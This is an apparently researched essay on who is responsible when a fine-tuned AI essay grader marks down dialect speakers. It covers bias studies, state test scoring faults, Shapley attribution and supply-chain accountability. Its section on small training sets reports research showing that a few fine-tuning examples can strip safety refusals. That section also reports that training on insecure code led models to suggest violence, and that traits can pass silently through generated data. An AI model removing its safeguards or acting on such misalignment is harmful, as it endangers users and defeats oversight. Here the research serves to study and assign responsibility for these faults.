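Gayed ruled out the mix of languages in the fine-tuning essays, which the company would have chosen, as the cause of the scoring differences. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost the same number of those essays (56 and 52), yet the grader scored Korean speakers low and Spanish speakers high. Chinese speakers wrote the most and still scored low. The cause could be the base model, the human scores used for fine-tuning, or a real difference in the essays. Telling these apart requires testing the base model as well as the grader.

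Yang and colleagues examined whether grading errors are larger when a model can identify a pupil's background. They had GPT-4o score each essay and, in a separate session, guess whether the writer was a native English speaker. When the guess was correct, GPT-4o's scores for non-native writers were about 0.21 points further from the human scores than its scores for native writers. Errors differed little by gender. Because the guessing was separate from the scoring, the study does not show that the model used its guesses in grading. Essays with many signs of a second language may simply be harder to score.

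To separate wording from content, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 20 essay questions and reworded each one in three ways while trying to keep the content the same. They told two models to ignore grammar, style and non-standard English. The models still took off points, on a scale of 1 to 10:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
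|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The same changes made little difference to scores for mathematics and programming. The study used only 20 essays and two older models, so the exact sizes of the penalties matter less than the fact that the instruction didn't remove them. The penalty probably comes from the provider's training, but a company that relies on one line in a prompt to remove it, without checking, shares responsibility for the result.

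Not every grader has this problem. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a scoring system built on a language model and found that spelling errors affected scores only when more than 30% of the characters were wrong. Padding an answer with meaningless text did not inflate its score. The system scored the content of answers rather than the quality of the writing, which suggests that these results depend heavily on what its developers set out to measure.

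The evidence on dialect is less direct. Many providers train their models with a reward model, a second model that rates possible answers by how likely people are to prefer them. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often rated text in African American English below equivalent text in mainstream English, and predicted human preferences about 4 percentage points less accurately for text in the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six language models favored standard American English when continuing text written in African American English. A provider's choices about whose preferences to collect could therefore bias a model against the dialect before any grading company fine-tunes it. But neither study tested essay grading, so neither shows how many points a pupil would lose.

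A company can test its grader for a gap between groups of pupils only if it knows something about who wrote the test essays. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) points out that ASAP, an older collection that many researchers use, has no information about the pupils' backgrounds. A company that tests only on ASAP therefore cannot find such a gap. ASAP 2.0 identifies about 3,300 essays by pupils who speak English as a second language, according to *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (2026).

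Race can affect scores more directly if someone includes it in the prompt. Hardy submitted the same third-grade story to ChatGPT twice, changing only the word "White" to "Black" in the description of the pupil. The score fell from 1 out of 2 to 0. This is a single pair, and chatbots often give different answers to the same question, so it proves little alone. But *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 also changed its scores for identical writing when the prompt mentioned a pupil's race, social class or type of school. The school or company that writes the prompt can prevent this by leaving such details out, although any dialect in the essay itself will remain.

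### Faults in state tests

In July 2025 a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some scores on the MCAS, the state's school test, did not match the pupils' essays. The district's assistant superintendent said that two scores were off by one and two points, and that a third essay had received 0 out of 7 but deserved a 6.

After the state education department learned of the problem, its testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) that the fault affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts. The department said this was one or two pupils per district on average, but these figures give an average of nearly ten essays per district.

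According to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, human scorers check the computer's work by reading 10% of essays in grades 3 to 8 and every essay in grade 10. A random check of one essay in ten would include about 140 of 1,400 faulty ones, but these would make up less than 0.2% of the essays checked and hardly change the average agreement between human and computer scores. Checkers would notice a 0 that should have been a 6 only if they looked for large differences on individual essays.

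The department described the cause only as a "technical issue", so it is unclear whose mistake it was. Cognia was responsible for the scoring, and the state had decided that a 10% check was enough. The state had given districts time to report errors before the scores became final, which is how the fault was discovered.

Texas has used an automated scoring engine for written answers on its STAAR tests since December 2023. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that the state received 64,489 requests to rescore written answers on reading tests in spring 2026, up from 21,620 a year earlier. Human scorers raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that rescoring changed the scores of less than 0.5% of all written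 answers on the reading tests. But rescoring on request can only correct errors that someone suspects, so pupils whose schools did not ask may have kept a wrong score.

Texas officials stress that their engine is not generative AI like ChatGPT, and the Massachusetts description would fit many kinds of software. The two cases are therefore better evidence about how states check automated scores than about foundation models. The states themselves decided to use less human scoring. In Texas, a spokesperson said scoring by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, about $5 or $6 for each pupil who took the reading tests.

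### Are human graders any better?

Human raters disagree with each other too. On ASAP 2.0, the agreement between two human raters has a κ of 0.745, which is lower than the agreement between the best fine-tuned models and human scores. This can happen because a model trained on many examiners' scores learns what they have in common rather than one person's quirks.

A grader trained on examiners' scores will also learn any prejudice the examiners share. If most of them mark down a dialect, a grader that does the same will have a higher κ, the measure of agreement with their scores, than a fair one. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) warns that high agreement may be a sign that a grader is perpetuating bias in the human scores. In that case the fault began with the examiners, but the company that fine-tuned the grader chose to treat their scores as correct.

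People may grade worse than software in some respects. *Measuring What Matters* notes that spelling errors had large effects on human scores in earlier studies, but not on scores from the system it tested. Jadhav and colleagues did not ask human raters to score their reworded essays, so their experiment can't show whether a teacher would have been fairer than the two models.

It is hard to compare computer and human scoring from the Texas figures. Computers had originally given 58% of the scores that went up, and people had given the other 42%. If people had scored a random quarter of the answers, a human score would have been about twice as likely to go up as a computer's. But answers that go to human scorers may be harder to score, and schools decide which scores to challenge. For a fair comparison, Texas would need to have people rescore random samples of computer-scored and human-scored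 answers, matched for difficulty.

Scoring can also go wrong without AI. The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that about 27,200 Texas pupils received extra credit in September 2026 after experts reviewed very short typed answers, which the automated engine had not scored. A state spokesperson gave the example of "ferst" for "first", which the original scoring rules might not accept. This affected far more pupils than the Massachusetts fault, though each probably lost much less than the pupil who received a 0 instead of a 6.

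AI graders should also be compared with whatever they replace. An AI grader may be an improvement on a teacher marking alone. But in Gayed's study, at least two trained raters scored each TOEFL essay, and a third stepped in if they were more than one point apart. GovTech reports that New Jersey used to have both a person and a machine evaluate each piece of writing, but has moved towards relying on automated scoring. The fair comparison there is between the machine alone and the machine and a person together.

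A second AI grader may not make up for the lack of a human one. Rangel and Davalos found 36 essays that at least two-thirds of the open-weight models scored two or more points away from the human score. The models scored 24 of these lower than the human score, and most of those 24 were long. If the human scores were right, a second model would probably have repeated the first one's mistake.

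## Can a harmful output be traced to the original model or to the fine-tuning?

Hacker and Holweg propose comparative testing to find out whether a score gap like the one in Gayed's grader comes from the base model or from the fine-tuning. This means running the same tests on the original and the fine-tuned model to see where a fault first appears.

To test the essay grader, the company might write 200 pairs of essays. The essays in each pair make the same argument equally well, but one is in mainstream English and the other in a dialect. The company has both the original model and the grader score every essay, with the same instructions and settings, and records each model's average gap within pairs. The difference between the two gaps is the change that came with fine-tuning. If another firm later modifies the grader, that firm can repeat the tests on its own version. These tests require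 the provider's cooperation, or at least access to the unmodified model.

Hacker and Holweg base a rule on the results. If the original model does not produce the harmful output, "at least not with statistical significance", the fine-tuning caused it and only the company that did the fine-tuning is liable. If the original model produces it in a statistically significant number of cases, the model's provider is liable. If fine-tuning made an existing fault worse, both may be liable. They allow a few exceptions, such as when a provider failed to warn customers about a limitation it knew of.

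They apply the rule to a chatbot that assesses who is eligible for car insurance. If the chatbot discriminates only after modification, they conclude that the problem must be in the fine-tuning data. This is a sensible first guess, but "must" is too strong, because the effect of fine-tuning depends on the original model as well as the data. The rule still gives both companies a reason to test early and keep records.

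### Small training sets with large side effects

Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but it has been clear since 2023 that further training can undo this. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, after which it complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Ordinary, harmless training sets also weakened the model's safeguards, though less. Qi and colleagues imagined a firm that makes a chatbot for high school students and relies on the original model's safety training, not realising that its own fine-tuning has damaged it.

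Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even if the firm screens its data for offensive content. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which 100 harmless examples, which a filter would not remove, were enough to severely degrade a model's safety.

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the training task. In *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.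 When the researchers presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. Nadaf did not find that difference in a smaller model's answers.

The largest comparison so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and compared every result with the model it started from. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

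Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the share of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ the share after. If a model goes from 20% bad answers to 60%, Δ is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, meaning that it has moved half of the way from where it started to the worst possible result.

After fine-tuning on the same 13 datasets, the average Δ was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Some of this range may be misleading, because Ministral also became less capable, which can look like misbehaviour, and the fine-tuning method may have reached too little of Qwen's unusual architecture to have much effect. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination of model and dataset only once. Still, a company that used one of these datasets could end up with a badly behaved product or a normal one, depending on whose model it used.

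When Domingues and colleagues trained the models on the same prompts with good answers, Δ stayed near zero, which is somewhat reassuring for a company with ordinary essays. But they also cite studies in which data caused emergent misalignment even though the individual examples, such as aesthetic preferences, were innocuous. A company therefore can't rule out the problem by checking its essays one at a time. It is still an open question whether examiners' prejudiced scores could cause it.

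### The result depends on the test

Comparative testing can only find faults that someone thought to test for. When fine-tuned on the insecure-code dataset, Domingues and colleagues' eight models scored an average of 0.00 on the eight questions that most researchers use to test for emergent misalignment. But on the team's longer test, discrimination rose by 0.18. A company that asked only the usual questions would have concluded that the training was harmless.

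Different tests can give opposite results about whether fine-tuning made a model more harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports on four small models fine-tuned on five harmless datasets. After training on school mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave fewer harmful replies than the original on one standard set of dangerous requests, and more on another. Hacker and Holweg's rule would clear the fine-tuning company on the first set and incriminate it on the second.

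Vishnubhotla and colleagues also trained a Qwen model to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter. The share of its replies to dangerous requests that a judge model labelled harmful rose from 27% to 49%. But models trained this way had begun to answer everything with single letters, and the judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. A grader trained to produce only scores might likewise answer a question about explosives with "4". Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting safety tests in the format of the task. For the grader, this means using paired essays, which are also closer to the real danger because the pupil never chats with the grader.

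### Faults that are hidden in the original

A fault can come mainly from the original model yet not show until after fine-tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, scoring each from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic bias. One was belief bias, in which believing or disbelieving a conclusion affects whether one judges the argument for it to be valid. On one measure of this bias, the original OLMo and T5 models scored 0.04 and −0.03. After each was fine-tuned on its usual dataset, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50.

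A comparative test would attribute both changes to the fine-tuning. But Itzhak and colleagues then swapped the datasets, training each model on the other's data. Most of the OLMo models still had negative scores, and most of the T5 models still had positive ones. Across all 32 biases, models with the same original resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. These models are old and small, and cognitive biases differ from dialect penalties, but the experiment shows that a fault nearly absent from the original model can still come mostly from that model.

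Itzhak and colleagues also repeated the training with three random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the examples. Some seeds produced almost no bias while others produced a lot. If a company trains its grader only once, the amount of bias may therefore depend on luck. The company can't blame the provider for bad luck, though, because it could have trained several versions and picked the fairest.

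Nadaf's study may explain how a fault can be hidden. Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned read the same text twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. Blocking this pattern of activity during fine-tuning on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the pattern to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Random patterns had no such effect. However, Nadaf studied only one model, and blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning what the training was supposed to teach.

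It would be unfair to call every hidden tendency a defect, since a model that could not represent a reckless speaker would write fiction poorly. A better test is whether a customer's ordinary fine-tuning brings the tendency out. A provider can check this before release by fine-tuning its own model on typical customer data. It may one day be able to check with less work, because Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

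### When there is little to compare

Some original models cannot grade essays. A model that has only learned to predict text may add another paragraph to an essay instead of scoring it. Even a model that follows instructions may use the scale differently from the grader. The open-weight models that Rangel and Davalos tested pushed scores towards the middle, and a model that gives almost every essay a 3 will show little gap between dialects because its scores barely vary. If the original's scores are half as spread out as the grader's, a gap of 0.10 in the original is equivalent to 0.20 in the grader. The company should allow for this before concluding that fine-tuning doubled the gap.

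If a pupil complains two years later, the provider may also have retired the original model, and the company can't repeat the tests unless it downloaded a copy. Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository where providers would deposit unmodified models. If a provider had not deposited one, the law would presume that the fault was the provider's, and the provider could rebut this by showing its evidence in confidence to a neutral third party. They acknowledge that this presumption would need new legislation. A repository of weights would leave out any filters and hidden instructions that the provider had placed around the model, so the deposited model might not behave like the one the company used.

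Rare faults are hard to attribute even when both models are available. The fault in the Massachusetts state test affected about one essay in 536. If a model made such an error at random at that rate, a test with 500 essays would miss it 39% of the time, and the company would need about 1,600 essays for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Comparing the error rates of two models takes many more essays. If the original model made the error once in 1,000 essays and the grader made it four times in 1,000, the difference could easily be due to chance.

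### A fault that needs both

Suppose the company suspects that its grader gives dialect speakers lower scores than other pupils for equally good essays. It trains three more graders, using another provider's model, a neutral set of scored essays, or both. The table shows the average gap in points for each combination.

| | Neutral data | This company's data |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | 0 | 0.05 |
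| This provider's model | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The model and the data each add 0.05 to the gap on their own. If the effects added up, the gap with both would be 0.10, but it is 0.30. The other 0.20 comes from the combination. For example, the model might already have a slight tendency to treat dialect as error, and the examiners might have marked dialect down slightly. Training on their marks would then strengthen that tendency.

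Each company can use an honest test to put most of the blame on the other. If the provider keeps its model fixed and changes the data, the gap rises from 0.05 to 0.30, so the data seem responsible for 0.25. The fine-tuning company gets the same increase by keeping its data fixed and changing the model, so the model seems responsible for 0.25. The two amounts add up to 0.50, which is more than the entire gap of 0.30.

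The Shapley value avoids this double counting. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), it was originally meant to divide a financial surplus fairly among the producers who created it together. It averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. Here, whichever of the model and the data comes first adds 0.05, and the other then adds 0.25. Each party's average is (0.05 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.15, and the two shares add up to 0.30.

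The answer still depends on what the company used for comparison. Suppose the other model had shown a gap of 0.20 with the company's data, instead of 0.05. The provider's share would then be (0.05 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.075 and the company's (0.20 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.225. The provider's share falls from half of the total to a quarter, although neither its model nor the company's data has changed. In a dispute, each side would have a reason to choose a comparison that reduces its own share.

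Hacker and Holweg's reliance on statistical significance can also make responsibility depend on how many essays are tested, which it should not. Suppose the gap varies between pairs of essays with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. With 200 pairs, the company would almost certainly detect the 0.30 gap in its grader but would usually miss a 0.05 gap in the provider's model, so under the rule the company would be solely responsible. Detecting the smaller gap reliably would take about 2,000 pairs, and then the two would share responsibility. It would be better to estimate the size of each gap, with its uncertainty, than to test whether it passes a threshold.

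Some faults depend on the pairing of a particular model with particular data. In subliminal learning, a model with some trait, such as a love of owls, generates unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers can acquire the trait, but only if the two share a base model, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). The training method may matter too, since *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) ties the effect to low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation. A company could run this risk if it used a model to write extra practice essays for training. People reading the essays would see nothing wrong with them, and the same essays might be harmless when used to train a different model.

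### Why a causal share is not a fair share

Equal causal shares of 0.15 do not mean that the two companies are equally to blame. The numbers in the table would be the same whether the provider had warned customers that its model underrated dialect and the company had ignored the warning, or the provider had known and kept quiet. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) also warns that the Shapley value can assign more blame to whoever contributes more to the task. If the comparison were with having no model at all, the provider would receive a large share of any fault because it supplied nearly all of the grader's ability to read.

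Blame also may not always be divisible. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the Shapley value to apportion blame within a group, but cites the philosopher D. E. Cooper's 1968 argument that collective responsibility cannot always be split among the members. If two people each hold one end of a ladder and both let go, it seems odd to tell the person who fell that each was half responsible.

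Courts do not always divide liability by causal share. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can claim the whole loss from any one of the liable parties, so the shares matter only when those parties divide the loss among themselves. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points out that each party's proportional contribution is hard to prove when different companies supply the data, train the model, fine-tune it and deploy it. It proposes dividing responsibility by how far each party's intent shaped the harmful output. This works well when a customer deliberately removes a model's safeguards, but it is less helpful for the grader, because neither company wanted dialect speakers to get lower scores.

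The Shapley value is more promising for dividing damages than for dividing blame. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* reports that Ferey and Dehez got reasonable results in 2016 when they applied it to cases where the damage from each person's action depends on what others did earlier. Fine-tuning is such a case, because the harm caused by the company's data depends on the model the provider trained.

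### Faults that build up along the chain

The table has only two factors, but a score passes through more steps before it affects a pupil. Neumann and Singh's *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* calls it a "cascade" when the parts of an AI system act on each other's outputs, so that effects build up, weaken or cancel out. In its example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. A language model then follows its instructions and writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress.

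A smaller version of this could happen with the grader. Suppose an essay deserves a raw score of 3.6, which the company's software rounds to 4, the pass mark. The 0.30-point gap lowers the raw score to 3.3, which the software rounds to 3, so the pupil loses a full point and fails the exam. The teacher sees only the 3, which looks reasonable for an essay near the borderline, and confirms it. An essay that deserved 4.2 would drop to 3.9 and still round to 4.

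Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison between soup and salad. A cook can take a bad tomato out of a salad, but in a blended soup it may be impossible to tell which ingredient is causing the odd taste, or the ingredients may be fine separately and bad together. Neumann and Singh argue that existing audits miss such faults because most examine either the model alone or the finished application. An audit of the model would not include the rounding, while an audit of the application might find too many failures among dialect speakers without finding the cause. Their example is hypothetical, and they propose directions for research rather than a test that is ready to use. But some of their recommendations are simple. If the company stored the raw score, the rounded score and the version of each component for every essay, an investigator could at least see where 3.6 became 3.

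### Testing the model, the system and society

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing for unfairness at three levels. The model level covers differences in outputs, the system level covers the decisions people and institutions make with those outputs, and the society level covers the cumulative effects of those decisions. The table applies these levels to the grader.

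| Level | What to measure | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The score gap between equally good essays, before and after fine-tuning | The provider and the fine-tuning company |
| System | How many pupils wrongly fail, and how often teachers correct the score | The school district, with the company's records |
| Society | Whether the same pupils lose out repeatedly, in school, job applications and elsewhere | Outside researchers, if they know which products use the model |

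Raman and colleagues recommend testing before and after release, using natural and artificial data, with tests run by outsiders as well as the companies. For the grader, the artificial essay pairs would help find a cause, and a sample of real essays that teachers had rescored would show how much harm the grader was doing.

Some researchers are cautious about asking providers to guarantee fairness in advance, because little is known about how a bias in an original model carries over into products built on it. They would prefer that providers study which biases survive fine-tuning and disclose who is using their models and for what. Without this disclosure, they warn, providers and the firms that build on their models may blame each other. A pupil marked down by an essay grader and later rejected by a recruitment tool cannot know that both products came from the same model.

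## Does shared or general-purpose work excuse anyone morally?

If the provider and the fine-tuning company both contributed to a low score, the provider can say that it built a general model and had never heard of the school, and the fine-tuning company can say that it relied on a model it could not fully inspect. Both statements may be true, but it doesn't follow that either company is blameless.

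### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government decision, Thompson observed, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued that we should ask what each official did, and whether something such as ignorance or compulsion excuses it, rather than blame whoever is at the top or blame everyone equally.

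In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described the same problem in computing, where groups write most programs and often include components from other developers. She also noticed that software companies claimed strong property rights over their products while disclaiming responsibility for the harm those products caused.

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that the problem has since become harder. A software company in the 1990s typically sold a finished product on a disk. Today a product often depends on services running on other companies' computers, and the companies involved can change from one use to the next. For example, a camera system that detects a face may send it to a separate service for identification, and the result may determine whether a third system raises an alert. Nobody controls the whole chain, and sometimes nobody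 can identify all the companies in it until it has produced a result.

Each party knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those firms deal with, but little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon. The provider of the grader's base model knows the fine-tuning company and might find out about the school district, but it knows little about the pupil. The pupil knows the school and may have seen the fine-tuning company's name on a screen.

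Not knowing is a weaker excuse for a party that could easily have found out. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that providers check their customers, as banks check new ones, to learn how they intend to use the model. A provider that never asks has a weak excuse for not knowing about the grader.

They also deny that everyone in a chain is equally responsible. They distinguish the parts that determine an outcome from those that someone could replace without affecting it. If the company moved the grader to another firm's servers, the pupil would get the same score. A different base model might well change the score, so the model provider can't claim to be as peripheral as the firm that rents out the servers.

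### What practitioners consider their job

In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems. The participants consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought someone else in the supply chain should deal with it. They came from four continents and worked at companies, at universities and on open-source projects, and all but one were men. Widder and Nafus found them through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and referrals.

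One academic had helped develop a general method for making machine-learning models more accurate. He could think of no worrying use for it beyond the ways people can abuse any machine learning. Another participant compared his work to making the equipment that makes pipe. He didn't see how he could have stopped a customer's customer from turning the pipe into gun barrels.

An engineer in the middle of the chain built translation demos from ready-made components. He did not take full responsibility for the components because they came from an open-source project, and he left it to the client who would deploy the service to deal with any bias in the translations. He assumed that an engineer working on machine translation would know about bias, although he was one himself.

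A technical lead nearer the end of the chain made virtual-reality software for defence clients. He was relieved that program managers dealt with the users, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

Participants therefore passed responsibility both upstream and downstream, even when they worked close to the user. The essay grader's chain ends with a teacher, who has nobody downstream to pass responsibility to.

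Widder and Nafus connect this attitude with modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that nobody has to understand how every part works. Widder (2023) explains in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* that modularity makes large systems manageable, but it also splits up the knowledge someone would need to notice a harm. Time and status matter too. One participant had no time in his working week for responsible AI, and some teams gave their ethics paperwork to contractors.

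Some participants had more influence than these answers suggest. One team removed parts of its face-detection tools that would have made it easy to identify people. A determined customer could still build a system to do that, but it would take more work. An engineer watched a client's videos of garment workers, who worked from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the software she was supposed to build would report them as doing nothing when they took breaks. Her team kept putting the project off until the client withdrew.

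The study had only 27 participants, so it can't show how common these attitudes are, and it predates ChatGPT. But an earlier interview study, *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), recorded a similar excuse from a developer, who said that whether a system still worked in ten years was "not under our control". Engineers' beliefs about their duties don't settle what those duties are, but the interviews are better evidence of what happens when nobody assigns them.

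Widder and Nafus adopt Lucy Suchman's idea of located accountability, in which people answer to those whose work connects with theirs, from their own position and with the partial knowledge they have. They don't expect every engineer to foresee every use. On this view, building a system means entering a network of working relationships, not finishing a device and handing it over. For example, an engineer at the model provider should be able to tell the fine-tuning company how the model handles dialect, and should want to know what the company finds.

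Such relationships can take much time. Widder and Nafus describe a project in North Carolina whose team held weekly meetings with community healthcare workers for 19 months, and less frequent ones for six months, to create a patient intake form. A grading company could do this with one school district but not with hundreds. A less time-consuming suggestion is for customers to ask suppliers routinely about their models and data, as buyers of physical goods already do. Asking may itself help, because it reminds the supplier that someone cares about the answer.

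### "Our technology is general-purpose"

Model providers can offer the excuse that their models have countless uses, most of them harmless. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2024), compares models with web browsers and calculators. He argues that if the law made the creators of such tools liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could create them. He would regulate high-risk applications instead.

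Blocking every harmful use would also block many harmless ones, as with the phishing emails discussed earlier. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) uses the example of a toaster, which can't be used to design a bioweapon but also can't do much besides make toast.

These arguments show that a provider can't reasonably be expected to prevent every harm, but it may still have a duty to prevent some. In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder find the generality excuse puzzling because it is unclear why a technology's other uses should override the harmful ones. A drug that helps most patients may still need a warning for the few it harms. Grimmelmann and Widder use six factors to explain when the appeal to generality is persuasive and when it isn't.

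In *When AI Moves Downstream*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf use a separate list of five features to judge whether a software developer is responsible for later uses of the software. The developer of a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run, has little responsibility for what other people write with it. The developers of software that matches DNA samples have more, because the data are sensitive and the software has a special purpose. The table applies the five features to the essay grader.

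| Feature | Model provider | Fine-tuning company |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the hardware | No bearing on the case | No bearing on the case |
| Risk | Customers will train the model further, which can change its behaviour | A wrong score can cost a pupil a place |
| Sensitivity of the data | Chose the text from which the model learned what ordinary English looks like | Chose pupils' essays and the examiners' scores |
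| Control over, or knowledge of, future users | Some through an API, almost none after a download | Knows each district that buys the grader |
| General or special purpose | General | Special |

Generality counts in the provider's favour, but it is only one of five features. The fine-tuning company can't claim it, since it sells software for grading essays. Grodzinsky and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI in general, where they find that risk, data and control are all reasons to assign the developer some responsibility. They are especially firm about data, because they regard choosing a model's training data as a kind of programming.

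Their compiler example also assumes that the compiler works well, which matters for Howard's comparison. The maker of a calculator isn't responsible for a fraudster's sums, but would be responsible if the calculator got 7 × 8 wrong. If a model reads one dialect less accurately than another, the problem is in the tool and will affect many ordinary uses. A district's choice of pass mark is a decision about how to use the tool. The general-purpose excuse therefore works much better for the pass mark than for the dialect gap.

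Grodzinsky and colleagues hold that developers with less control over later users have more responsibility. This makes sense if the developer chose to give up that control. A provider that publishes a model's weights knows it can't recall them, so it has more reason to test the model first. Brown likewise advises policymakers to consider how developers release a system when allocating responsibility for its harms. But the principle would be unfair to a school district, which never had any control over the model.

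### What a party owes after handing over its work

Someone who delegates work can still be responsible for it, though people often assume that responsibility passes to whoever takes over the work. Widder recalls that Nike at first denied responsibility for the sweatshop conditions in which workers made its shoes, because it had outsourced the work to a subcontractor. But Nike had chosen to outsource the work and was selling the shoes.

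The argument for nested accountability is that a party's choices continue to have effects after it hands over its work. The provider's choice of training text still influences the pupil's score after fine-tuning. The company then chooses the essays and examiners, and the district sets the pass mark. Since these later choices don't cancel the effects of the earlier ones, delegating work makes another party responsible without excusing those already involved.

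Delegation can still transfer a task. Suppose the provider finds a small dialect gap in its model and warns customers to test for it before grading anyone's work. Testing the grader is then the company's job, and the provider does not have to repeat the test. But the provider still has to answer for whether its warning was accurate and clear. If it knew the company could not run such a test, it also has to explain why it supplied the model for grading.

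The argument also assumes that one party's blame doesn't reduce another's. A provider that knew of the gap and kept quiet is just as much at fault even though the company failed to test. Compensation, however, is limited to the loss, so a pupil who had to pay $1,000 for a private course shouldn't receive the full amount from both the provider and the company.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* takes a compatible position on regulated organisations that use AI. It would hold suppliers accountable according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, but the organisation using the system would remain just as responsible. The school district therefore could not excuse ignoring its pupils' complaints by pointing to the supplier's duty.

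Nested accountability matters more when the people who use a system don't suffer from its mistakes. A school district that is careless with an essay grader loses very little, so the pupil can't rely on the district's self-interest for protection. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), a study of real incidents, found that people who interact with generative AI tend to take on little risk of harm in return for its benefits, and that this weakens one path of accountability.

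### Is it fair to be responsible without control?

We normally blame people only for things they could have known about and influenced. The provider doesn't set the pass mark, and the district can't retrain the model. Holding each party fully responsible for the pupil's lost place would mean blaming it partly for decisions that others made.

Nested accountability avoids some of this unfairness because each party answers for its own layer. It also doesn't require complete control. Widder and Nafus suggest asking what a technology makes easier or harder instead of "do I have full control, or not?" The team that removed parts of its face-detection tools couldn't prevent facial recognition but could make it harder. Similarly, the grading company can't stop a district from relying on a borderline score, but it could design the grader to send those essays to a teacher by default.

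The objection is strongest when a party had no real chance to gain control. According to Cobbe and colleagues, many AI services come with standard take-it-or-leave-it contracts, in which providers reserve the right to change or withdraw the service but disclaim responsibility for what happens when customers use it. A small grading company that asked for test results and received none has a better excuse than one that never asked, but not a complete one, because it could still have tested the grader or decided not to sell it. When a pupil complains, the provider can't consistently say it lacked control, because its contract gave it the right to change or withdraw the service.

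Some harm will remain even if everyone is careful. Suppose the provider publishes its tests, the company checks for dialect gaps, and the district has teachers reread borderline essays, but a pupil who deserves a 4 still gets a 3. It seems wrong to blame anyone, or to tell the pupil that the mistake is nobody's concern.

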